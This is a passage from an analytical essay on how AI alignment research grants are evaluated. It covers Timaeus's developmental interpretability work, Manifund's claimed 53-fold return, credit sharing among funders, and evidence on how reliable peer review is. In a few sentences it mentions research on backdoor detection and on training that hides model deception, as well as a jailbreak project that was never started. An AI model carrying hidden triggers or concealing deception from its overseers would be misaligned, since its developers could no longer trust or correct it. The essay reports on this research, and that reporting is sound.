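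Timaeus (2024) reported four months later that the transitions were real in the toy model. In the language model, they fitted the theory's definition but were not necessarily fast, so the team began to call them "developmental stages". The hypothesis no longer required all structure to form in such stages, only enough to be useful. The revision is sensible but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Timaeus became substantially more confident in the agenda. Richardson also thought the agenda was viable and that the work had confirmed the importance of phase transitions, but admitted to not being well placed to judge.

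The estimates are uncertain. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests several estimation methods on simplified networks for which researchers can calculate the true coefficient. Two systematically overestimated it at typical parameter settings. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which grew partly out of Timaeus's work, acknowledges that the theoretical status of these estimates is unclear, because some conditions of the relevant theorems do not hold for all neural networks. In theory the choice of β should not affect the result, but in practice it does, and estimates for large networks can be unrealistic. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026), from the same line of research, still left the best way to choose such settings to future work.

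These errors would matter less if they stayed about the same throughout training, because the stages depend on how the estimate changes rather than on its exact value. They are a bigger problem for comparing two models or certifying that a model is safe.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR.AI, had a more general worry. He had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice and wanted stronger evidence before believing this one. He supported Timaeus in 2024 anyway, because the team had executed well and he expected it to change direction if the theory turned out to be a dead end. (Gleave disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that it might rent more desks from his organization.)

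That support was for a second project, described in Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. The team asked for $670,000 to apply its methods to four safety problems and received $80,680. Hoogland reported in the final update, from August 2026, that the team had not published its main work on evaluating models by their internals, although some of the ideas went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. The team also did not build the planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers, but other researchers succeeded with a closely related method. Work on why training might hide deception instead of removing it led to a position paper and further research. The team never started the project on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

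These projects were the most direct attempt to turn the theory into safety techniques, and more than two years later none had done so in the form the team had proposed. With an eighth of the money, the team could hardly have finished everything. The agenda has had more success in attracting researchers. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work full time on this and related approaches, compared with one to ten for natural abstractions.

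### From $143,200 to $160 million

When the team applied to Manifund, it had already sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program with the same main donor. Both approved the requests a few months later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus from its own process and $29,400 from Lightspeed. The Long-Term Future Fund also contributed before mid-2024. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025).

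In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, a nonprofit briefly called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus, including Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who first proposed applying singular learning theory to alignment. The founders wanted a single large organization partly because they planned to automate much of the research, which takes a lot of computing power and engineering. They also thought their methods complemented each other, because developers might use singular learning theory to decide when to intervene in training, but not what behavior to aim for.

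Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, then gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far.

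### The 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) estimates what its early regrants to Timaeus would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that 53-fold return, Manifund's $143,200 would be worth $7.6 million, compared with the $5.2 million that all of its regranting has cost so far.

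Manifund considers 20% conservative, since about half the founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for a new organization led by Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus. Nobody has published how much the funder cared about either group, so any share is a guess. The result depends heavily on that guess and on whether one counts the conditional money:

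| Money counted | Share for Timaeus | Return | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million | 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| $160 million | 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| $108 million | 20% | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
| $160 million | 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million |
| $108 million | 5% | 9-fold | $1.3 million |

If only the unconditional money counts and Timaeus gets 20% of the credit, the regrants almost exactly match the program's cost. If the full grant counts, they cover the cost as long as Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit. Even the lowest figure in the table would be an excellent return for an investor.

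The calculation also leaves out dilution. Manifund treats each year's donations as one funding round and assumes that the project sells the same share of its "impact equity" every year. When a real startup issues new shares, earlier investors' stakes shrink. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of its equity each year, three later rounds would have left the 2023 donors with about half of their original stake (0.8³ = 0.51). The return would fall to 27-fold, and the regrants would be worth $3.9 million. If it had sold a tenth each year, the regrants would be worth $5.6 million. Manifund does not specify the share.

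### Money raised and good done

Investors value a startup at what they expect it to earn, but the grants a nonprofit receives are its cost to donors. Manifund's formula would still give a 53-fold return if Resolution spent the whole $160 million and learned nothing useful. Resolution says that all of its research bets could fail, and that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the most advanced models. One of those nonprofits was Timaeus, whose work Resolution praises for reaching practical applications in models with billions of parameters.

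A large follow-on grant is still evidence that a funder with specialist staff, who can question a team directly, expects the team's future work to be very valuable. That judgment is better informed than one based on a web search, but it is a forecast, and in this case it came from one funder, about an organization that was a few weeks old. Like Wentworth's grants, it was also not independent of earlier funders' decisions. Hoogland told Richardson that Manifund's public support had built credibility and had probably helped significantly in securing later money.

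The sums have also grown because funders have more to spend. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A group that kept the same share of this budget would receive about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024, even if its work had not improved. Coefficient Giving treats its spending only as a proxy for how many good opportunities it is finding.

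Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding without Manifund, and Hoogland says the regrants let the team start months earlier. If both are right, Manifund should get credit for a few months' head start and some added security, not for a quarter of everything that followed. Manifund argues that such a head start is very valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. This is a good argument for quick grants, as long as later delays don't cancel out the months gained in 2023.

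As a general measure, follow-on funding would undervalue some useful results. The original grant was meant to test whether an approach was viable. If the team had shown convincingly after six months that it wasn't, other researchers could have avoided years of wasted work, but the team would not have received $160 million. Wentworth's telephone theorem would also score the same whether it was true or false, as long as funders stayed interested.

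Manifund wants to use the measure to change how donors behave. It complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay for an obviously good project. Austin Chen of Manifund remembers regrantors doing this with Timaeus. A reader proposed that large funders repay the first funders of any project they support, so that small funders would stop avoiding projects that are likely to get money later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has a similar arrangement. Repayment would probably speed up grants, but it would also reward small funders for guessing what large funders like instead of finding projects that large funders miss.

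### Manifund's reviews of its own regrants

By that standard, Manifund's earlier review is the better evaluation. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, chose three regrants that seemed great and three that seemed poor fits for the program, and described the verdicts as low-confidence "hot takes".

Besides the Timaeus grant, Richardson liked a $37,000 grant to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology that had been running on $35,000 a year. Its audience grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it. Richardson's third favorite was a $9,000 grant toward the 2024 edition of a survey of AI safety research. The survey came out as planned and attracted money from other donors, but it got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition. Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors who had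 funded it, was less enthusiastic about the result than Richardson.

The three poor fits received $550,000, compared with $189,200 for the three favorites. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, for a benchmark so confidential that readers learned almost nothing about it, and Richardson worried that the benchmark would help companies build more capable models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication the center was starting. Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organization that Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

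Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers had been out for only two weeks. He suggested that Manifund look instead at his earlier grant for WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, which had had more time to show results. Gleave also defended his choice, arguing that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups with any influence in the EU and could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

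Hendrycks was right that two weeks is too short to judge results, but Richardson was mainly judging whether the grant needed a regrantor, since a donor who admires the center's work can give to it directly. Chen added that the three grants weren't necessarily bad, only poor examples of what regranting can do that other funders can't. So the review contains no clear example of a failed regrant, but it does raise the question of whether the money went to work that would otherwise have lacked funding. The 53-fold return doesn't take this into account, and its highest score went to a team that two other funders were about to support.

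In 2026 Manifund published a list of its greatest hits as part of an appeal for donations. Timaeus came first. The list also includes Hendrycks's $190,000 grant for WMDP, because the benchmark is now a standard test for researchers trying to remove dangerous knowledge from models. The other entries are ChinaTalk, Apollo Research, and Bloom and Neuronpedia together. These grants and one to Rob Long add up to about $740,000, or 15% of the $5.1 million that Manifund had regranted by mid-2026. The list does not cover the results of the other 85%, some of which is too recent to judge.

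Manifund had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank all its regrants in hindsight, and put the top five and the eighth on the list. It published the full ranking, so outsiders can check it. But a language model ranking grants by success will probably favor those with the most public success, such as large later grants and well-known users, and may miss good results that few people have written about.

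The smallest grant to an individual on the list is perhaps the most convincing. In October 2023 Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. It paid for five weeks of research, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of Claude Opus 4 at Anthropic's request. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". Nobody can know whether Eleos would exist without those five weeks, but if it does $2 million more good than it costs, the grant was worthwhile if it raised the chance of Eleos existing by at least about 0.4 percentage points.

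## What the cases share, and why research success is hard to judge

All of these grants paid for alignment research, and all left enough behind for people to argue about.

| Grant | Money | Stated aim | What appeared | Who used it | How the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, 2019 | $30,000 | Thesis on mild optimization and corrigibility | Thesis, papers on side effects and power-seeking | Alignment researchers and philosophers | Strong in 2021, weaker after Turner turned against the main theorem |
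| Vanessa Kosoy, 2020 | $100,000 | Mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment | Forum posts, later a thesis and formal papers | A small group; outsiders built a simple agent | Unclear in 2022, better by 2026 |
| John Wentworth, 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test natural abstractions | A theorem, no working tools | A small group of theorists | By 2026 the theory looked stronger, the tools were still missing |
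| Logan Smith, 2022–23 | $40,000 per half-year | Language model tools for alignment | Joint paper on sparse autoencoders | Interpretability researchers, including Anthropic's | Very good in 2024; now clearly influential, but of doubtful value for safety |
| Joseph Bloom, 2023 | $25,000 | Six months of research | Software for sparse autoencoders | Interpretability researchers | Better as the tools spread |
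| Two members of the steering team, from 2023 | $40,000 | Conference papers on activation steering | Two preprints | Method widely used, the papers' share unclear | No later review |
| Timaeus's founders, 2023 | $143,200 | Find out in six months whether developmental interpretability is viable | Papers and a way to find stages in training | Perhaps 10 to 50 people in related work | Promising in 2024, Manifund's top hit in 2026 |

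Most of these grantees had already shown other researchers what they could do. Kosoy had introduced infra-Bayesianism three months before her grant, Wentworth had been posting ideas before any funder paid for them, and the steering team's main results were already on a forum. Sempere noticed the same pattern among the 2018 and 2019 grantees. But people with an audience are also easier to track, and someone who worked alone for six months and then took another job would probably never appear in a table like this one.

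The grants' stated aims were a poor guide to their results. Turner, Wentworth and Smith's most important results were not the ones their grants described, though Kosoy worked on the same theory throughout. The steering papers' aim was the easiest to check and apparently wasn't met, but the method spread anyway.

The cases differ most in how soon anyone used the work. Other researchers could download Bloom's software and try it the same day, while Kosoy's theory took almost six years to lead to a working agent. Opinions of the work also changed for different reasons. Sparse autoencoders came to look somewhat less promising because other people tested them. Turner's theorem is still correct, but he changed his mind about whether it describes real AI systems.

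### Credit and delay

Timaeus, Wentworth and Bloom each had several funders. If every funder claims the whole result, the same success is counted several times. But the claims may add up to almost nothing if funders count only what would have been lost without their own money. The same problem arises with the two teams that discovered the same use for sparse autoencoders, since either team's work might have been enough without the other's.

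Sempere mentioned a compromise from game theory, the Shapley value, when considering how much credit the fund deserved for Robert Miles's videos. Each contributor's share is the average of what they would add on arrival across every possible order of arrival, and the shares always add up to the total. If either of two teams would have delivered a method worth $1 million, whichever arrives first adds $1 million and the other adds nothing, so each team's share is $500,000.

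This is a fair way to divide the credit, but a donor deciding whether to fund a second team still needs to know what the applicant and the other funders plan to do. A fund can ask about these plans on the application form, before there is any success to take credit for.

Follow-on funding can be an especially misleading measure of what a grant changed. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) compares people who won British awards with those who applied and failed, weighting the groups to make them more alike. The winners later raised significantly more research money, but the two groups' publications and citations did not differ significantly. If alignment funding works the same way, a small grant could lead to a much larger one without leading to better research, which is another reason to doubt Manifund's 53-fold return. The comparison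 with alignment funding is inexact because many of the unsuccessful medical applicants presumably had a research job to go back to, whereas an independent alignment researcher who gets no grant may have to stop.

Early verdicts only loosely predicted later ones in this table, which makes delay a bigger problem. After two years, an evaluator would have rated Turner's grant well above Kosoy's, but by 2026 the order was much less obvious. Funders can't simply wait, since some of these grantees reapplied every six months.

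Evaluators could, however, judge the same grants after one, three and six years and keep the earlier verdicts for comparison. That would show how reliable early verdicts are, and if they are very unreliable, funders could stop paying for them. Later evaluations aren't always better, though. Someone who evaluated the Moscow hub after it closed would have learned more about the effects of the war than about the merits of the grant.

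### Work that is easy to see, and reviewers who know the grantee

An evaluator can count the people who use a piece of software but not the bad plans that a conversation prevented. If evaluators reward what they can count, applicants will propose more work with countable results. The critic of the video game grant quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that research without publication isn't science. A reader replied that peer-reviewed publication has been the norm for only about half a century. Both have a point, and a forum post explaining what the researcher tried would give the critic most of what they wanted.

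Asking the grantees also helps, and Sempere did so in a few cases. But an evaluator who relies on private answers has to trust the grantees more, and readers have to trust the evaluator.

Reviewers in a field this small often know the grantees or share their funders, but they can still be critical. Wentworth's most thorough critics were fellow alignment researchers, and Turner has been among the harshest critics of his own theorem. These examples only include people who spoke up, and nobody knows how many others kept quiet out of politeness.

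A shared approach may bias reviewers as much as friendship does. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarizes research showing that evaluators tend to mark down work that is far from their own. A panel of interpretability researchers might therefore underrate Kosoy's mathematics even if none of them had met her. One way to avoid this is to divide the review. Outsiders can check a proof or find out whether people use a tool. The fund then needs insiders only to judge whether the result matters for alignment, and it can pick some who work on something else.

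### One large success in a hundred grants

Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of equal size. Sixty return nothing, 39 return 1 unit of good each, and one returns 200. The average is 2.39 units per grant, and the one large success accounts for 84% of the total.

An evaluator who picks 23 of these grants at random, as many as Sempere reviewed, will miss the large one 77% of the time. The other grants average about 0.4 units, so the fund will then look about a sixth as good as it is. The other 23% of the time, the sample will include the large one and average about 9 units, so the fund will look almost four times as good as it is.

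The success rate is much easier to estimate. Forty percent of the grants returned something, and most samples of 23 would give a rate between 30% and 50%. The trouble is that the success rate says so little about the average, as a comparison with three other invented funds shows:

| Fund | Grants returning nothing | Grants returning 1 | Grants returning 200 | Success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
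| Cautious | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.80 |
| The fund above | 60 | 39 | 1 | 40% | 2.39 |
| Bold | 80 | 18 | 2 | 20% | 4.18 |
| Poor | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0.20 |

The best and worst of these funds have the same success rate. A random review of 23 grants from the bold fund would miss both of its large successes 59% of the time, in which case the evaluator could not tell the bold fund from the poor one.

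This bears on an argument in the comments on the 2021 review. Sempere had found a success rate of 30 to 40% disappointing. One reader instead thought the results were so good that the fund must be taking too few risks, but wasn't sure they would still think so after an hour's thought. Another participant found it odd to think better of a fund because more of its grants had failed. They argued that this makes sense only if the best opportunities are also the most likely to fail and safe ones are worth much less than the average gamble. If an organization's results could fall anywhere along a long tail, rather than being all or nothing, they would count repeated failure against it and success in its favor.

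The first reader agreed about such organizations but worried that a fund with many modest successes might be choosing projects that look normal and safe, and so excluding the extreme end of the distribution. If the tail is heavy enough, such a fund could do worse than a lottery among its applicants, though the reader thought this implausible for the Long-Term Future Fund. Another comment added that a fund whose grants all looked easy to explain would deserve this suspicion, and that the Long-Term Future Fund had perhaps moved slightly in that direction.

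A middling success rate doesn't support either side, because it is compatible with a fund that is too bold, too cautious or about right. Knowing how the value was spread across grants wouldn't settle the matter either. As the first reader pointed out, if the top grants hold less of the total than expected, exceptional grants may be rarer than people thought, the fund may be missing them, or it may have been unlucky. A review like Sempere's can usefully show how often grantees deliver what the fund paid for and which kinds of people tend to do so, but it doesn't measure how much good the fund did.

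One commenter wanted an extra category for grants that did far better than expected, and guessed that the note-taking program Roam might belong in it. Looking for such grants separately is probably the best way to improve this kind of review. The evaluator would ask people in the field about every grant to find the large successes, then use a random sample only for the rest. In the first example, this would give an average close to 2.39, but that estimate would depend mostly on how well the evaluator had valued one grant. If the large success were worth 100 units instead of 200, the true average would be 1.39, and valuing the other 99 grants more carefully would not correct the error.

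### How well experts' scores predict results in ordinary science

Alignment funders rely on experts' opinions both to choose grants and to evaluate them afterward. Researchers have studied such opinions most closely at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score applications for medical research. The NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better, and mostly funds applications in percentile order until the money runs out.

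In a 2015 study, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 projects that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions, a peer-review score that was worse by one standard deviation, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer highly cited papers and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that the applicants' track records didn't show.

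Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), reanalyzed the 102,740 projects with percentiles of 20 or better, the range in which most funding decisions now fall. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity among these projects. Given one project with more citations than the median and one with fewer, choosing by score would identify the more cited one 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among the 1,987 projects with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

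These results are consistent with each other. The median project in Li and Agha's data had 116 citations, but a few projects with far more raised the mean to 291. When citations vary this much, a 15% difference between groups can be real and still be almost useless for choosing between two good proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that panels can recognize the top 2% and the weak applications but can't distinguish well among those in between. Even their success with the top 2% may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists may attract both better scores and more citations.

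Both analyses cover only funded projects, so they can't show whether panels reject brilliant ideas. Wang describes a rare partial exception, in which one NIH institute used extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act to fund 165 projects that it would normally have rejected. The citation impact per dollar of these projects did not clearly differ from that of 458 projects with better scores.

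Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues reproduced the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about which applications were better. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* explains that each reviewer was consistent, but they differed on how many weaknesses should lead to a given score.

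Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together, but different panels agreed no more than they would have by chance. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before the panels met. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. If grantmakers behave similarly, a unanimous vote at one fund is weak evidence of how another group of managers would have voted.

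The finding of no agreement is limited because the NIH had funded all 25 applications. Reviewers who can easily tell good proposals from bad ones may still appear unreliable when they see only good ones. Statisticians who later examined the full range of NIH applications estimated a reliability above 0.6, where 1 would mean that differences in scores came entirely from the applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the weaker applications 81 to 82% of the time, compared with 33 to 35% for the top ones, and that greater expertise didn't help. This suggests that experts evaluating alignment grants will mostly agree on the failures but disagree about the potential big successes, which are the grants a fund that relies on a few hits most needs them to judge correctly.

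Using more reviewers would make scores more reliable, up to a point. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single reviewer's score had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, and the average score from the usual three to five reviewers had a reliability between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the three smaller funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Stable differences between strict and generous reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so correcting for them would hardly help. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than the others.

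By the same formula, if one fund manager's score has a reliability of 0.2, the average of five has a reliability of 0.56. Five managers scored Wentworth's 2021 grant, while one person, using a search engine, reviewed the 2018 and 2019 rounds. Reviews of results could be more reliable than these figures suggest, because finished work may be easier to judge than a proposal.

Wang tested an idea that the Long-Term Future Fund had adopted based on an argument: one person's enthusiasm is a better sign than general mild approval. Some science funders now let one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang examined 10,625 papers rejected by a leading AI conference and asked which ones it should have accepted if it had had more room. Choosing the papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as choosing at random. The papers with the best average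 scores ended up 7.75 percentile points higher in the citation rankings than those with one enthusiast.

This is evidence against the fund's policy, but it is weaker than it looks. The conference's reviewers didn't have to reserve a scarce vote for their favorite, so a high score may have meant less than a fund manager's excitement. An average percentile also gives little extra weight to a huge success, and huge successes were the reason for the policy. In addition, citations were available for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

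### Forecasts, audits, paid reviewers and public votes

Grantmakers could record predictions before they know how a project turns out. The fund's managers thought that precise forecasts took too long, but readers suggested simpler versions. One wanted managers to write down what results, after a certain time, would make them glad they had made the grant. Another proposed labeling risky bets in advance, so that nobody could decide afterwards that a failed grant had always been a long shot. Adding a label takes seconds and would address this excuse, which is the most common one. But it won't help much in judging grants that have only a small chance of great success. If a manager gives each of 100 grants a 1% chance of being a huge hit, and those estimates are right, there is still a 37% chance that none of them will be.

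Short self-assessment forms with random audits would also be cheap. One commenter doubted that any incentives could make the answers trustworthy, and preferred even a very quick outside check of whether a project had taken place. An audit can reveal that a reported paper doesn't exist, but is unlikely to show that a grantee has honestly overrated a real one.

Asking people to rank their own work avoids part of this problem, because they can't put everything first. In *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to an AI conference to rank those papers. Over the following 16 months, the papers that authors put first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they put last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one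 of their authors.

The advantage over reviewers was smaller than this suggests. When Su and colleagues used each method to pick papers likely to be in the most cited quarter, the authors' rankings were right 31.8% of the time and the reviewers' final scores 30.7%. Authors also had no reason to rank their papers dishonestly, because the rankings didn't affect which papers the conference accepted. If a funder asked grantees to rank their own projects, the rankings would help identify each person's best work but wouldn't show how one person compares with another. They might also reflect popularity more than importance.

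Paid outside reviewers could do more, but the commenter who suggested them proposed spending only about 2% of grant money. For the fund's average grant, that is about $860, which buys about a day and a half of work at the commenter's rate of roughly $570 a day. A reviewer could search for the results and call the grantee in that time, but could not assess infra-Bayesianism.

A fund could instead use the same money to review fewer grants. Five reviewers working one day each would cost roughly $2,900 per grant, so 2% of all the money the fund gave away would have paid for reviews of almost a third of its grants. Because experts disagree so much, five short reviews are probably worth more than one long one, except where the work is too technical to judge in a day.

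In 2021, the head of EA Funds also suggested paying perhaps $2,000 for any evaluation that got more than 120 points from EA Forum readers, whatever it concluded. This would have kept the fund from choosing its own judges. As the head admitted, people could game the scheme, and forum readers may prefer entertaining criticism to careful analysis.

Forum readers already do some of this work without pay. Each year, LessWrong users spend a couple of weeks nominating older posts, a month writing reviews and critiques, and two weeks voting. The site has also experimented with prediction markets on which posts will do well. The annual review is a rare case of people in the field returning to old research on a schedule, and authors can use it to say what they now think of their own work.

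A grant evaluator could match the results to a list of grantees in an afternoon, but the votes would be a weak measure of research quality. The *voting results for the 2024 review* list 363 voters, only 135 of whom cast six or more votes, and people with more standing on the site have more influence. A commenter in *Are we full of bullshit?* worried that only very active users would spend all their points, and asked why posts that nobody had reviewed could still reach the final vote. Many voters can't check a theorem, and readable essays compete with technical results. Software and study grants are included only if someone writes a post about them.

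None of these methods shows what would have happened without the money, but a lottery could. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick the best 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among them at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards some grants by lottery after a quality check, and Wang reports that applicants favor the idea by about two to one. An alignment fund that was short of money, as the Long-Term Future Fund was in 2023, could choose at random among applicants close to its funding bar, then track both those it funded and those it turned down.

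Luck already decides many such cases, so a draw may be less unfair to the losers than it sounds. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of the funded projects would sometimes have missed out with a different set of reviewers. With 50 winners and 50 losers, a fund could learn within two years whether its grants keep people in alignment research. For example, if 35 of the winners but only 20 of the losers were still in the field, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The fund still couldn't tell whether its grants produce more of the rare large successes, because there might be only one among all 100 people, and chance could have put that person in either group.
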